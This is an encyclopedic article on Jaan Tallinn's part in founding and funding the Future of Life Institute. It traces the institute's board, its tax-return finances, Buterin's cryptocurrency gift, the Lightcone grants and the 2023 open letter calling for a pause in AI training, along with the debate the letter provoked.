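# Jaan Tallinn's role in founding and funding the Future of Life Institute

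## The founding of the institute in 2014 and Tallinn's place in it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants to reduce extreme risks from technology, above all from artificial intelligence (AI). Five people founded it in the Boston area in 2014, including Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his first fortune at the internet-calling company Skype. Tallinn gave the institute some of its first money and joined its board in its first year. Volunteers ran the institute at first, but it now has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe.

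The founders were concerned with existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Tallinn divides these into natural risks, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and technological ones. In an April 2015 interview with Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, he argued that the natural risks have been with humanity throughout its history and are not necessarily growing. Technological risks grow with the power of the technology, which he sees as the reason to work on them now.

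### Tallinn's money and his concern

Tallinn grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia, studied physics at university and spent about a decade writing computer games. He then worked with the entrepreneurs Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis, first on the file-sharing program Kazaa and from late 2002 on Skype. He told Edge that Zennström and Friis were Skype's main founders and that seven people received founding shares, though journalists often call him a co-founder. He sold his shares when eBay bought Skype in September 2005. The price of the company was $2.5 billion, according to *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He later invested in other technology companies, including the AI developers DeepMind and Anthropic. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, cites an outside estimate of $900 million for his net worth in 2019 and reports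 that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency.

Tallinn's concern about AI began with the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist in California. He came across them in 2007 or 2008, while he was still at Skype and looking for something else to do. Yudkowsky's central claim was that powerful AI will not turn out well unless people work to make it do so. Popular Science's 2018 profile *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* describes how Tallinn wrote a program to collect the essays and put them in order, spent most of a year reading them, and then emailed Yudkowsky. The two met in 2009 at a bakery-café in Millbrae, near San Francisco, and talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn gave $5,000 to Yudkowsky's employer, which took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000.

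Kahn instead traces Tallinn's worry to his investment in DeepMind, but the dates do not fit. Tallinn recalled on the podcast Manifold in 2026 that he had known Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, since about 2011, two years after the meeting with Yudkowsky.

Tallinn thought he could offer more than money. He calls himself a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results, and he looked for a cause where one more person would make a large difference. He thought he could not change much about global warming or inequality, but he could help with existential risk because few people of any standing would speak about it. He told Edge that he took the arguments, put them in his own words and used his "street credibility" to bring them to people who might not have listened to Yudkowsky.

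The first institution to come out of this was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, which Tallinn founded in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. He says he persuaded Price that the subject mattered, and according to Popular Science he initially spent close to $200,000 on the centre. Its researchers also study climate change, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Tallinn told the magazine that these were "really just gateway drugs", meaning subjects that might draw people in and lead them to AI.

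### How the five founders came together

FLI came two years later, and Tallinn's part in starting it is less clear. In the 2023 interview, he described both organisations as results of the same effort to bring the arguments to new people. But he thought Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who became FLI's first president, "already was very primed to these arguments".

It seems most likely that Max Tegmark was the driving force behind the institute and that Tallinn was an early and willing partner. While touring with his book *Our Mathematical Universe*, which appeared in January 2014, Tegmark visited MIRI with his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark. He told people there that he was thinking of spending more of his time on existential risk, and asked how he could help. Within months he had a new organisation and a board of well-known advisers. Tegmark told the story in the epilogue of his book *Life 3.0*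 (2017). In the retelling in SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna, then a Harvard student, set up the institute. Tallinn said in 2015 that he "helped to co-found" an organisation at MIT "led by Max Tegmark". None of these accounts establishes who first proposed the institute, or when Tallinn and Tegmark first discussed it.

The founders' contributions are better documented. Tegmark had academic standing and contacts. He recruited an advisory board that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the geneticist George Church and the physicist Stephen Hawking, as well as the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman, whom he already knew. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had previously founded the Foundational Questions Institute with Tegmark, according to the Berggruen Institute's short biography *Max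 Tegmark*. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers, according to the institute's account of its history on PolitJobs' recruitment page *Future of Life (FLI)*. The institute had no paid staff, so she was the closest thing it had to a manager. Chita-Tegmark became treasurer.

Tallinn brought ties to the organisations already working on the subject. FLI considered three of them sister organisations: CSER, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Tallinn had co-founded CSER, and by 2018 he had given money to MIRI and more than $310,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute. He saw introducing these groups to one another and coordinating their work as part of his job. FLI also had a gap to fill, because MIRI decided in 2014 to concentrate on technical research and leave outreach to the others.

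Chace reports in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast* that CSER, the Cambridge centre, is more academic and slower-moving than FLI and covers a wide range of risks, while FLI concentrates on nuclear weapons and AI. FLI's focus only partly matches Tallinn's own priorities. When asked to rank existential risks in Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he put AI first, synthetic biology second and dangers nobody has thought of yet third, and did not include nuclear weapons.

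### The launch at MIT and the two founding dates

FLI launched on the evening of Saturday 24 May 2014 with a panel discussion in an auditorium at MIT, "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", moderated by Alda. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists the speakers and their subjects. Church spoke about synthetic biology, and Ting Wu, also a Harvard geneticist, about personal genetics. The economist Andrew McAfee discussed automation, prosperity and inequality, and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek discussed near-term AI and autonomous weapons. Tallinn's subject was long-term AI and "singularity scenarios", in which machines surpass human intelligence and change the world in unpredictable ways.

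He was the only one of the five founders on the panel. His subject was the closest to the institute's purpose and the one a 2014 audience was most likely to find far-fetched. This fits his idea of lending his name to unfamiliar arguments, although nobody has explained how the organisers chose the speakers. The Cambridge centre reported the news a week later in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (CSER, 2014), which describes Tallinn as one of five founding members.

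Sources give different dates for the institute's founding. Future of Life Institute's *Our history* dates both the founding and the launch to May 2014. An older version of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* gives March 2014, and many later descriptions repeat that month. The simplest explanation is that the founders began working together in March and presented the institute to the public in May. Tegmark wrote that FLI was "officially launched" on 24 May, which is consistent with an earlier, informal start. There must have been one, because the Atlantic ran an interview about the ideas behind the institute on 9 May, according to a reference in Wikipedia. It is still unclear what happened in March, which may have been a first meeting or a legal registration, but the answer doesn't affect the account of Tallinn's role.

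### What Tallinn put in at the start

Tallinn and a second donor, Matt Wage, supplied the seed money. The founders' accounts from 2014 and 2015 do not give the total or each man's share. The institute's Form 990 for 2014, the public tax return that most US nonprofits must file every year, shows total income of $201,329, all of it from contributions (ProPublica, *Future Of Life Institute*). Tallinn's direct gifts to FLI that year cannot have exceeded this amount, and they were probably smaller because Wage and perhaps others also gave. The total is close to what Tallinn had spent on starting the Cambridge centre, but this does not show that he also supplied nearly all of FLI's money.

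Volunteers did the work at first, so a modest gift was enough to start the institute. It spent $22,410 in 2014 and kept almost nine-tenths of its income for the following year. It began operating on a larger scale only with Elon Musk's gift in 2015.

It is also difficult to find out who gave what in later years. The public copy of a Form 990 usually omits donors' names. Many wealthy people also give through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose holder irrevocably gives money away and then recommends grants from it. The organisation that manages the account pays the charity, and the donor's name need not appear. Tallinn now does much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants in regular rounds, mostly from his money. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* reported in 2026 that he had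 helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through the SFF. The SFF did not exist when the institute was founded in 2014.

The value of Tallinn's contacts and reputation cannot be quantified. Church advised both CSER and FLI, so Tallinn may have helped recruit him, but Church also worked near MIT, and Tegmark could have approached him without help. Tegmark valued the association with Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute (2015) reprinted his introduction to the Edge interview, in which he wrote that Tallinn's ambition "makes even the goals of Skype seem modest". For a group of academics and students with no record in the field, a backer from a famous technology company was presumably worth more than his share of $201,329. That is a judgement about how such projects win attention, and no document from 2014 confirms it.

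### Directors and executives

Tallinn's formal position has barely changed since then. He is a director, which in a US nonprofit means a member of the board. Several FLI employees have titles such as "Director of Policy" but do not sit on the board. The board is legally responsible for the organisation. It appoints the chief executive, oversees the finances and, at FLI, approves the institute's public positions. A director has one vote and, acting alone, cannot give orders to staff.

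The table shows the five founders' positions. The last row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Our people*, and the other rows come from tax returns in ProPublica's database.

| Year | Tegmark | Aguirre | Chita-Tegmark | Krakovna | Tallinn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | President | Director | Treasurer | Secretary | Director |
| 2020 | President | Secretary | Treasurer | Not listed | Not listed |
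| 2021 | President | Secretary | Treasurer | Director | Director |
| 2022 | President | Secretary and executive director | Treasurer | Director | Director |
| 2023 | President | Treasurer and executive director | Secretary | Director | Director |
| 2024 | President | Secretary and executive director | Secretary | Director | Director |
| Current | Chair | President and chief executive | Secretary | Board member | Board member |

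Tallinn's absence from the 2020 return is probably due to how the form was filled in. The return lists only a president, a treasurer and a secretary, so whoever prepared it seems to have entered only the officers. Krakovna is also missing, and both are listed again the following year.

No founder drew a salary from FLI before 2021. The institute then began to pay the people who ran it. In 2022 Tegmark received $466,421, Aguirre received $391,144, and Chita-Tegmark received a smaller sum. In 2023 and 2024 Tegmark's pay came from a related organisation instead. Tallinn's and Krakovna's pay is zero in every return that lists them.

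Aguirre now runs the institute day to day, with staff for policy, communications, grants and a programme on the long-term future. Tegmark chairs the board. He and Chita-Tegmark hold two of its five votes, so to carry a decision Tallinn would need the support of at least one of them, or of both Aguirre and Krakovna. How the five have voted is not public. Tallinn sometimes speaks for the institute, as he did in April 2024, when he gave the opening speech at an intergovernmental conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna.

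## Tallinn's gifts compared with those of Musk and Buterin

Two other donors have given FLI far more money than Tallinn has. Elon Musk pledged $10 million in 2015. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave coins with a paper value of $665.8 million in 2021. Gifts traceable to Tallinn in public records total $377,000, or $630,000 with grants from a fund that probably held mostly his money. The true total is higher, because these figures leave out his share of the seed money and any other gifts he made directly.

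The table shows how much FLI took in and spent. The figures up to 2024 come from the Forms 990 in ProPublica's database, and the spending for 2025 comes from the *Finances* page on FLI's website.

| Year | Contributions | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.2 million | $0.02 million |
| 2015–2019 (total) | $12.8 million | $10.6 million |
| 2020 | $0.48 million | $0.47 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million |
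| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million |
| 2025 | Not yet published | $46.2 million |

Before 2021, FLI never raised more than $3.3 million in a year. A gift of a few hundred thousand dollars mattered a great deal then, but hardly at all once Buterin's gift had made the organisation much larger.

### Musk's pledge and the 2015 research grants

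Musk announced his $10 million gift in January 2015, eight months after FLI's launch at MIT, to fund research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. FLI held an open competition for the money, received nearly 300 applications and announced about $7 million for 37 projects that July. FLI calls this the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. Most of the money therefore went to outside researchers, but running the programme gave FLI, a volunteer organisation, a standing in the field that it had lacked.

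FLI's tax returns show contributions of $2.1 million for 2015, so it did not receive Musk's $10 million at once. The 2015 total probably included a grant of about $1.2 million that Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, made in August 2015, according to the grant database Longterm Wiki. If so, at most $0.9 million of Musk's money passed through FLI's accounts that year, and the rest must have arrived later or gone to researchers by another route. FLI received $12.8 million over the five years to 2019, which is consistent with payment in instalments, but this can't be confirmed from the returns because they don't name donors.

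Open Philanthropy continued to give FLI smaller grants, including general support of $100,000 in 2017, $250,000 in 2018, $100,000 in 2019 and $176,000 in 2020. It expected FLI to use one $100,000 grant mainly for another call for research proposals on AI risk. According to the Effective Altruism Forum, Open Philanthropy gave FLI $1.9 million in total, three times the larger of the two figures for Tallinn.

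### Buterin's coins and what they fetched

Buterin's gift to FLI came from his holdings of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a joke cryptocurrency. As a publicity stunt, its anonymous creators had sent half of all the coins to his public wallet without asking him. By May 2021 a speculative boom had made them worth billions of dollars on paper. Buterin did not want them, so he destroyed most of them and gave others to charities, including FLI.

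The size of the gift attracted little notice until *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) reported it in Politico almost three years later. FLI then had only about two dozen employees.

A charity normally records such a gift at the market price on the day it arrives. FLI could not have sold all its coins at that price, because sales on this scale push the price down. Its tax returns show that it lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and $90.0 million in 2022. The coins sold for about $542 million if only the 2021 loss came from SHIB, or about $452 million if both losses did. Buterin's own figure is about $500 million.

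The higher end of that range seems more likely, since some of the 2022 loss probably came from ordinary investments that FLI had bought with the proceeds. Markets fell sharply that year, and FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* record about $60.8 million in further losses on investments it had not sold. By the end of 2022, it held $28,400 in digital assets.

### Where the money went in 2022

FLI spent $379.0 million in 2022, mostly on grants to other charities, which its accounts put at $372.7 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists $4.4 million for the institute's own activities and describes Buterin's gift as partly an endowment for later years. The report also presents a selection of grants totaling $3.7 million, or 1% of the year's grants, including $1 million for CSER, Tallinn's earlier venture at Cambridge.

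FLI's largest known grant established the Lightcone Foundation, a new organisation under nearly the same leadership. The grant was $162.6 million, according to Kindora, a company that compiles US tax data on grants. (Lightcone Infrastructure, a Californian nonprofit that Tallinn also funds, is a separate organisation.) FLI gave a further $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation, which helps to start new organisations. Kindora's year labels are unreliable, but the Lightcone Foundation's tax return confirms that it received its grant in 2022. The Future of Life Foundation probably received its grant at about the same time.

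Together these two grants make up about half of the $372.7 million. The grants selected for the annual report account for less than $4 million of the remaining $185 million. Some of the rest may have gone into donor-advised funds, where Lightcone put its own first $10 million, but no public list of the 2022 grants is complete enough to confirm this.

Lightcone exists to support the Future of Life Foundation, mainly by making grants. Its 2022 return, reproduced by the nonprofit database Siviq, lists four directors: Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn. Tallinn was expected to spend about six minutes a week on the role. The return counts one of the four as independent, presumably Tallinn, since FLI paid the other three. At the end of 2022 the foundation held $147.7 million, so Tallinn had a vote on a sum more than 200 times his recorded gifts to FLI.

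### How Buterin's money came back as new contributions

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) tax returns show net assets of $1.2 million at the end of 2023 and a rise in contributions to $21.1 million in 2024. Little of that money appears to have come from new donors, since an earlier version of FLI's *Finances* page lists only $85,000 in 2024 income from "individual and new donors". The tax returns alone could suggest that FLI had almost run out of money and then found generous new donors.

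Lightcone's grants account for the difference. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* page lists a $21,050,000 grant to FLI. Adding the $85,000 gives $21,135,000, which is within $2,000 of the contributions on the 2024 return. For 2023, according to the watchdog site InfluenceWatch's profile *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, FLI reported income of $624,714 to the European Union's register of lobbyists, including $600,000 from one individual. Adding Lightcone's $4,250,000 grant to FLI gives $4,874,714, exactly the figure on the tax return.

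Most of FLI's "contributions" in 2023 and 2024 were therefore money from Buterin's 2021 gift, returned by a related foundation. Contrary to some press reports, Musk was not FLI's main source of money in 2023. FLI has consistently said that it covers its deficit from its endowment, which is correct if the endowment includes Lightcone.

The endowment has allowed FLI to expand without much fundraising. In 2025 its spending rose to $46.2 million, more than two and a half times the 2024 figure. Tallinn's $630,000 would have covered about five days of spending at that rate. Of the 2025 total, $26.7 million went to grants to other charities, $6.5 million to outside contractors and professional fees, $5.8 million to media and outreach, and $5.0 million to staff.

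FLI describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and says that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Tallinn has given far less but still has a vote. In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from the institute, and Aguirre replied on its behalf. By then FLI had long since sold the coins and moved much of the money to Lightcone, so Buterin, its largest donor, could not withhold any of his gift even if he objected to how it was used.

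### What can be traced to Tallinn

The best record of Tallinn's giving to FLI is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list of the grants it has recommended since 2019. FLI appears as a recipient in three rounds.

| Round | From Tallinn | From SFF's own fund | From Jed McCaleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2019 | – | $130,000 | – |
| First half of 2020 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
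| Second half of 2020 | $347,000 | $23,000 | – |
| Total | $377,000 | $253,000 | $10,000 |

McCaleb is a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who also gave through SFF in those years. SFF's own fund was donor-advised, and the list does not show who had paid into it. Because Tallinn helped finance SFF, much of the $253,000 was probably his too. He therefore gave at least $377,000 through SFF, and $630,000 is a reasonable upper estimate.

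These are recommendations and do not show when the money arrived. In 2020, SFF's recommendations for FLI totaled $510,000 and Open Philanthropy listed another $176,000, but FLI recorded only $481,825 in contributions. At least $200,000 must therefore have arrived in another year or not at all.

The next table compares the other main donors with both figures for Tallinn.

| Gift | Amount | Multiple of $377,000 | Multiple of $630,000 |
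|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin, value when given | $665.8 million | 1,766 | 1,057 |
| Buterin, his estimate of proceeds | $500 million | 1,326 | 794 |
| Musk, 2015 pledge | $10 million | 27 | 16 |
| Open Philanthropy, all grants | $1.9 million | 5 | 3 |

The multiples are too high because they leave out everything Tallinn gave outside SFF, including any gifts between the founding and 2019. FLI confirms that he "has donated to FLI in the past" but does not say how much, and there is no reason to assume he gave nothing outside SFF.

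Tallinn's gifts to FLI from 2014 to 2024 must total less than about $7 million. FLI received $710.1 million in contributions over that period, including $665.8 million from Buterin, $10 million from Musk and $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Another $25.3 million was FLI's own money, returned through two grants from Lightcone. The remaining $7 million or so did not all come from Tallinn. FLI counts more than 1,800 donations since its founding, and InfluenceWatch names the charity Founders Pledge among its other funders.

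Tallinn almost certainly gave FLI less than $7 million in that period, which is less than Musk pledged and about 1% of what Buterin gave. This estimate assumes that all of Musk's $10 million passed through FLI's accounts. If some of it went straight to researchers, other donors could have given that much more. In that case Tallinn could in principle have matched Musk, though nothing suggests that he did, and he still could not have come close to Buterin.

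Tallinn's money also mattered more just before Buterin's arrived than the ratios suggest. His $377,000 in 2020 equaled 78% of FLI's contributions that year. In the second round of 2020, FLI was the third-largest recipient of the grants under his name, behind Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and MIRI. FLI had about $2.4 million in the bank and no payroll, so it would have survived without him. Still, he was probably its most important donor at the time, and he might have remained so without the SHIB boom.

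### From recipient to fellow funder

SFF lists no grant to FLI after 2020 in any round up to 2026. Most likely, FLI no longer needed one because it had half a billion dollars. It next appeared on SFF's list in the second half of 2023, as a funder of grants alongside Tallinn.

FLI put about $1.5 million into that round. The largest share, $769,000, went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The Future Society, which works on AI governance, received $365,000, the Oxford China Policy Lab $252,000 and the research group AI Impacts $162,000. Tallinn gave the same four organisations another $251,000 and funded the rest of the round alone. One of his grants was $223,000 for the MIT research group run by Tegmark, FLI's president. Tallinn had by then stopped funding FLI itself through SFF.

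In 2024 FLI contributed another $1.0 million to a special round on devices built into AI chips that could limit how people use the chips. FLI's money went to universities and to the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, while Tallinn put $2.7 million into three companies. The biotechnology entrepreneur Blake Borgeson added smaller sums to both sets of grants. The split may have arisen because a US charity can give to other charities more easily than to businesses.

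Over the two rounds FLI supplied about $2.5 million, four times as much as it had been due to receive from Tallinn and SFF's own fund together. FLI does not appear on the list for the 2025 or 2026 rounds. Tallinn's main partner in 2026 was Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy.

### FLI's place in Tallinn's wider giving

Tallinn's recorded gifts to FLI are small, but his total giving is much larger. In 2020 he publicly committed to five years of donations, with the amount tied to the price of ether, Ethereum's currency (Tallinn, *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*). For 2024 he owed $42 million, which was 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, $2,100. He gave well above that amount. *Jaan Tallinn’s 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that his donations paid for $51 million of grants that year, plus $2 million for administration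 and software. He gave over $4 million more in the first quarter of 2025 and promised at least $10 million to that year's SFF round.

The $630,000 that Tallinn is recorded as giving FLI is just over 1% of what he gave in 2024 alone. He has given several times as much to other organisations in single grants. In 2024 he gave $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, for its work on safe AI. In 2023 he gave $3.2 million to the team at the Alignment Research Center that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

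Kahn wrote in 2020 that Tallinn had arguably done more than Musk to address the danger from AI. That may well be right for the field as a whole, where Tallinn has backed hundreds of projects year after year. But Musk did more than Tallinn for FLI by funding the programme that made it well known. Buterin has paid for nearly everything at FLI since 2021, and Tallinn's money mattered most in the first year and in 2020.

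## The 2023 pause letter and the institute's other campaigns

In its best-known campaign, a March 2023 open letter, FLI asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Tallinn took part in the discussions that led to the letter, signed it and defended it in interviews. FLI says its staff wrote the text.

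### Conferences, films and pledges before 2023

FLI held its first large conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where AI developers met economists, lawyers and ethicists. An open letter on making AI beneficial accompanied the conference, and Musk's grant programme followed. In January 2017 FLI brought a similar group to Asilomar in California and drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for developing AI safely. The state of California endorsed them the following year, according to FLI's timeline.

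FLI also campaigned against autonomous weapons. In November 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about drones that choose and kill people without a human decision. By FLI's count, the film has had more than 100 million views. In 2018 FLI published a pledge never to help develop such weapons. The pledge had more than 2,400 signers at its launch, and Fortune (2018) reported that they included Musk and the co-founders of DeepMind.

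FLI also lobbied governments. It opened a Brussels office in 2021, and its team of three influenced some of the most disputed parts of the EU's AI Act, according to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico report. An adviser to a centre-right member of the European Parliament found the team pragmatic but "sometimes a bit too worried about technology".

Tallinn's role in these early campaigns, beyond his board seat, is undocumented. The campaigns required little of AI companies. DeepMind's founders, for example, could promise not to build killer robots without giving up any business. Chace notes that in 2023 FLI moved from calling for debate to calling for an immediate halt. That halt would have required the companies to stop their main work.

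### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week before the letter's date. The pause was to include "all key actors" and be open to outside checks. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

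During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit the labs' compliance. FLI also wanted lasting policy changes, including new regulators, government tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. It did not ask for an end to AI research in general or for the withdrawal of existing products.

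The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, suggested a limit on the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI had not disclosed that amount for GPT-4, so outsiders could not have worked out an exact limit from it.

According to the same FAQs, FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign.

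### Who signed, and who did not

Bengio, Russell and Musk were among the first signatories, along with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. Some researchers at DeepMind signed, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not.

Early counts of the signatures differ. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* counted more than 1,800 on 31 March, while FLI claimed on the same day that 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. Tallinn recalled tens of thousands of signatures in the first few days, enough to cause technical problems. FLI may have had a backlog of unchecked names. Its website now shows 31,810 signatures.

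Some of the early signatures on the letter were false. FLI had circulated it under embargo, but someone shared it on social media before the institute was ready, and people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed. FLI then improved its checks and said that all the names at the top of the list were genuine. That assurance covers only the prominent signatories, so the total number of signatures is best treated as approximate.

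### Tallinn's part in the letter

Tallinn gave the fullest account of the letter's origin on The Cognitive Revolution in April 2023. FLI held a catch-up call on 21 March, a week after GPT-4 came out. Participants had noticed growing public alarm about the race between AI companies and thought FLI could use its experience with open letters. The letter is dated 22 March, although the first press reports appeared on 29 March. Tallinn said that it was written quickly and that several more weeks would have produced a much better text.

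Tallinn knew the letter's drafting well enough to describe how the six-month figure was added to and removed from successive versions. He said "we" throughout, which could mean the institute as a whole, and did not claim to have written any of the text. He probably commented on drafts, but there is no evidence that he was an author.

Tallinn was tenth on the list of signatories, according to the copy in Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). There is no public record of a board vote on the letter. FLI later released an interview with him on its podcast as *Special*, so it was evidently content to have him speak for the campaign.

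### Why he wanted a pause

Tallinn said one purpose of the letter was to create common knowledge. Many people, including some inside the AI labs, were worried about the race but did not know how many others were. A public list of names would show each of them that the others were worried too, and that the others also knew the worry was shared.

He also wanted to press the labs on timing. OpenAI had written that it might be important "at some point" to slow the growth of computing power used for new models. Tallinn thought the labs made many sensible statements of this kind but never said when they would act. FLI quoted OpenAI's statement in the letter and replied, "That point is now."

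Tallinn did not expect six months to be enough to make AI safe. He told Chace that he wanted a longer pause, perhaps an indefinite one, and that FLI had debated the choice at length. FLI settled on six months because if the labs rejected an indefinite pause, people could say that the labs would have accepted a shorter one, whereas failing to manage even six months would make it clear that the competition between them was out of control. If the labs did pause, that would show that pausing was possible.

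This reflected Tallinn's very high estimate of the danger. He put the risk of a life-ending disaster at 1% to 50% for each new generation of AI, meaning each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. He took 7%, the geometric mean, as a middle value and thought five or six more generations were possible. He said that by then humanity would be more likely dead than not.

His middle value doesn't support that conclusion. If each generation carries a 7% risk, the chance of surviving six is 0.93⁶, or about 65%, leaving a 35% risk of disaster. The risk exceeds 50% only at the tenth generation. A 35% chance of extinction would still be ample reason to pause, but these were rough guesses made in conversation.

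### The dispute over present harms

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had co-written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and favoured a story about AI "that benefits the supporters of FLI". She called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged".

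Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, objected on different grounds. Her research concerned how existing AI could worsen extreme risks such as climate change and nuclear war. She argued that AI could do so without reaching human-level intelligence, and that lesser risks also deserved attention.

Tegmark replied that both short-term and long-term risks were serious, and that FLI had cited the researchers only to support particular sentences. The FAQs mention FLI's work on the EU's AI Act, discrimination and misleading claims about AI. The letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of human control. But Mitchell was right about the letter's priorities, because its central demand, a pause in training, applied only to future systems and would have done nothing about bias in products already on sale.

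FLI's later campaigns focused more on present harms. In October 2023 FLI and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter on current and future harms, and in 2024 FLI started a campaign to ban deepfakes. In March 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companion apps. It is not clear whether the 2023 criticism caused this change.

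The broader objection has persisted. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to distract from the harm their products do now. This may be true of some executives, but it fits FLI's letter less well, since the heads of the leading companies refused to sign it.

### Whether a pause could work

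Critics also objected that a pause would help rivals or could not be enforced. The Center for Data Innovation, an industry group with backing from Google, Cisco and eBay, warned that it would give China an advantage, according to a news report reproduced in ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023). Mollman (2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause and saw problems with companies acting together. Tallinn took Pichai to mean that governments would have to step in.

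FLI answered that the pause would affect only a few companies and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. It cited the precedent of scientists in the 1970s who halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they had agreed on safety rules. But most of those scientists were academics, who had less to lose by waiting than companies competing for customers and investors.

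Tallinn argued that limits on AI training could be enforced because training a frontier model takes so much computing power and energy that only a few organisations can do it, and governments can see where it happens. He compared training to enriching uranium, which is harder to hide than the later movement of nuclear material. He told Chace that he hoped the US government would register all AI labs and then forbid any model that needed more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

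He argued that Chinese labs were not racing as hard as the American ones and that China's government would not tolerate the release of an uncontrollable system. He added that over two years or more, countries would need international agreements on computing power like those on nuclear technology. This exposes a weakness in FLI's case, because the assurance that nobody could catch up applied to a six-month pause, but Tallinn wanted a much longer one, which would have depended on agreements that did not exist. He also accepted that military action might one day be necessary against a state or organisation that insisted on building dangerous AI.

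### Musk and the EU register

Critics also suspected that the letter served the interests of Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left it. Early news reports strengthened the suspicion. Arise News, for example, described FLI as "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation". That description came from the EU's transparency register, where lobbying organisations declare their funding. SABC News used the milder description "a major donor", and Reuters corrected its 31 March story to say the same.

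The reports do not give the year of the figures, but it was probably 2021. FLI received almost no contributions in 2022, and VICE World News reported that Musk gave $4 million in 2021. This is consistent with FLI's tax return for that year, in which contributions other than Buterin's came to $4.7 million. Musk would therefore have been the main donor only if the register left out Buterin's cryptocurrency. With it included, Musk gave about 0.6% of that year's contributions.

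(The $4 million also affects the estimate of Tallinn's giving. On the same assumptions as before, the most he can have given FLI from 2014 to 2024 falls from about $7 million to about $3 million.)

In its reply, FLI addressed Musk's influence more than the sums. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that the campaign was "not about one company". By May 2024 FLI's entry in the register also mentioned Buterin's gift, according to InfluenceWatch.

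Musk may still have stood to gain from a pause. He announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, and a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have helped any newcomer catch up with OpenAI. But he doesn't seem to have expected one. "I didn’t think anyone would actually agree to the pause," he said in June, according to Fortune (2023), adding that he had wanted to put his view on record.

### What followed the letter

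In mid-April 2023 Tallinn still thought the letter had a real chance of bringing about a pause. Two weeks later he told Semafor he was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded had not signed (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, 2023). Anthropic replied that it had a policy of not signing petitions but welcomed the debate. Conjecture, a small London AI firm he had also backed, did support the letter, and its chief executive, Connor Leahy, signed just above Tallinn.

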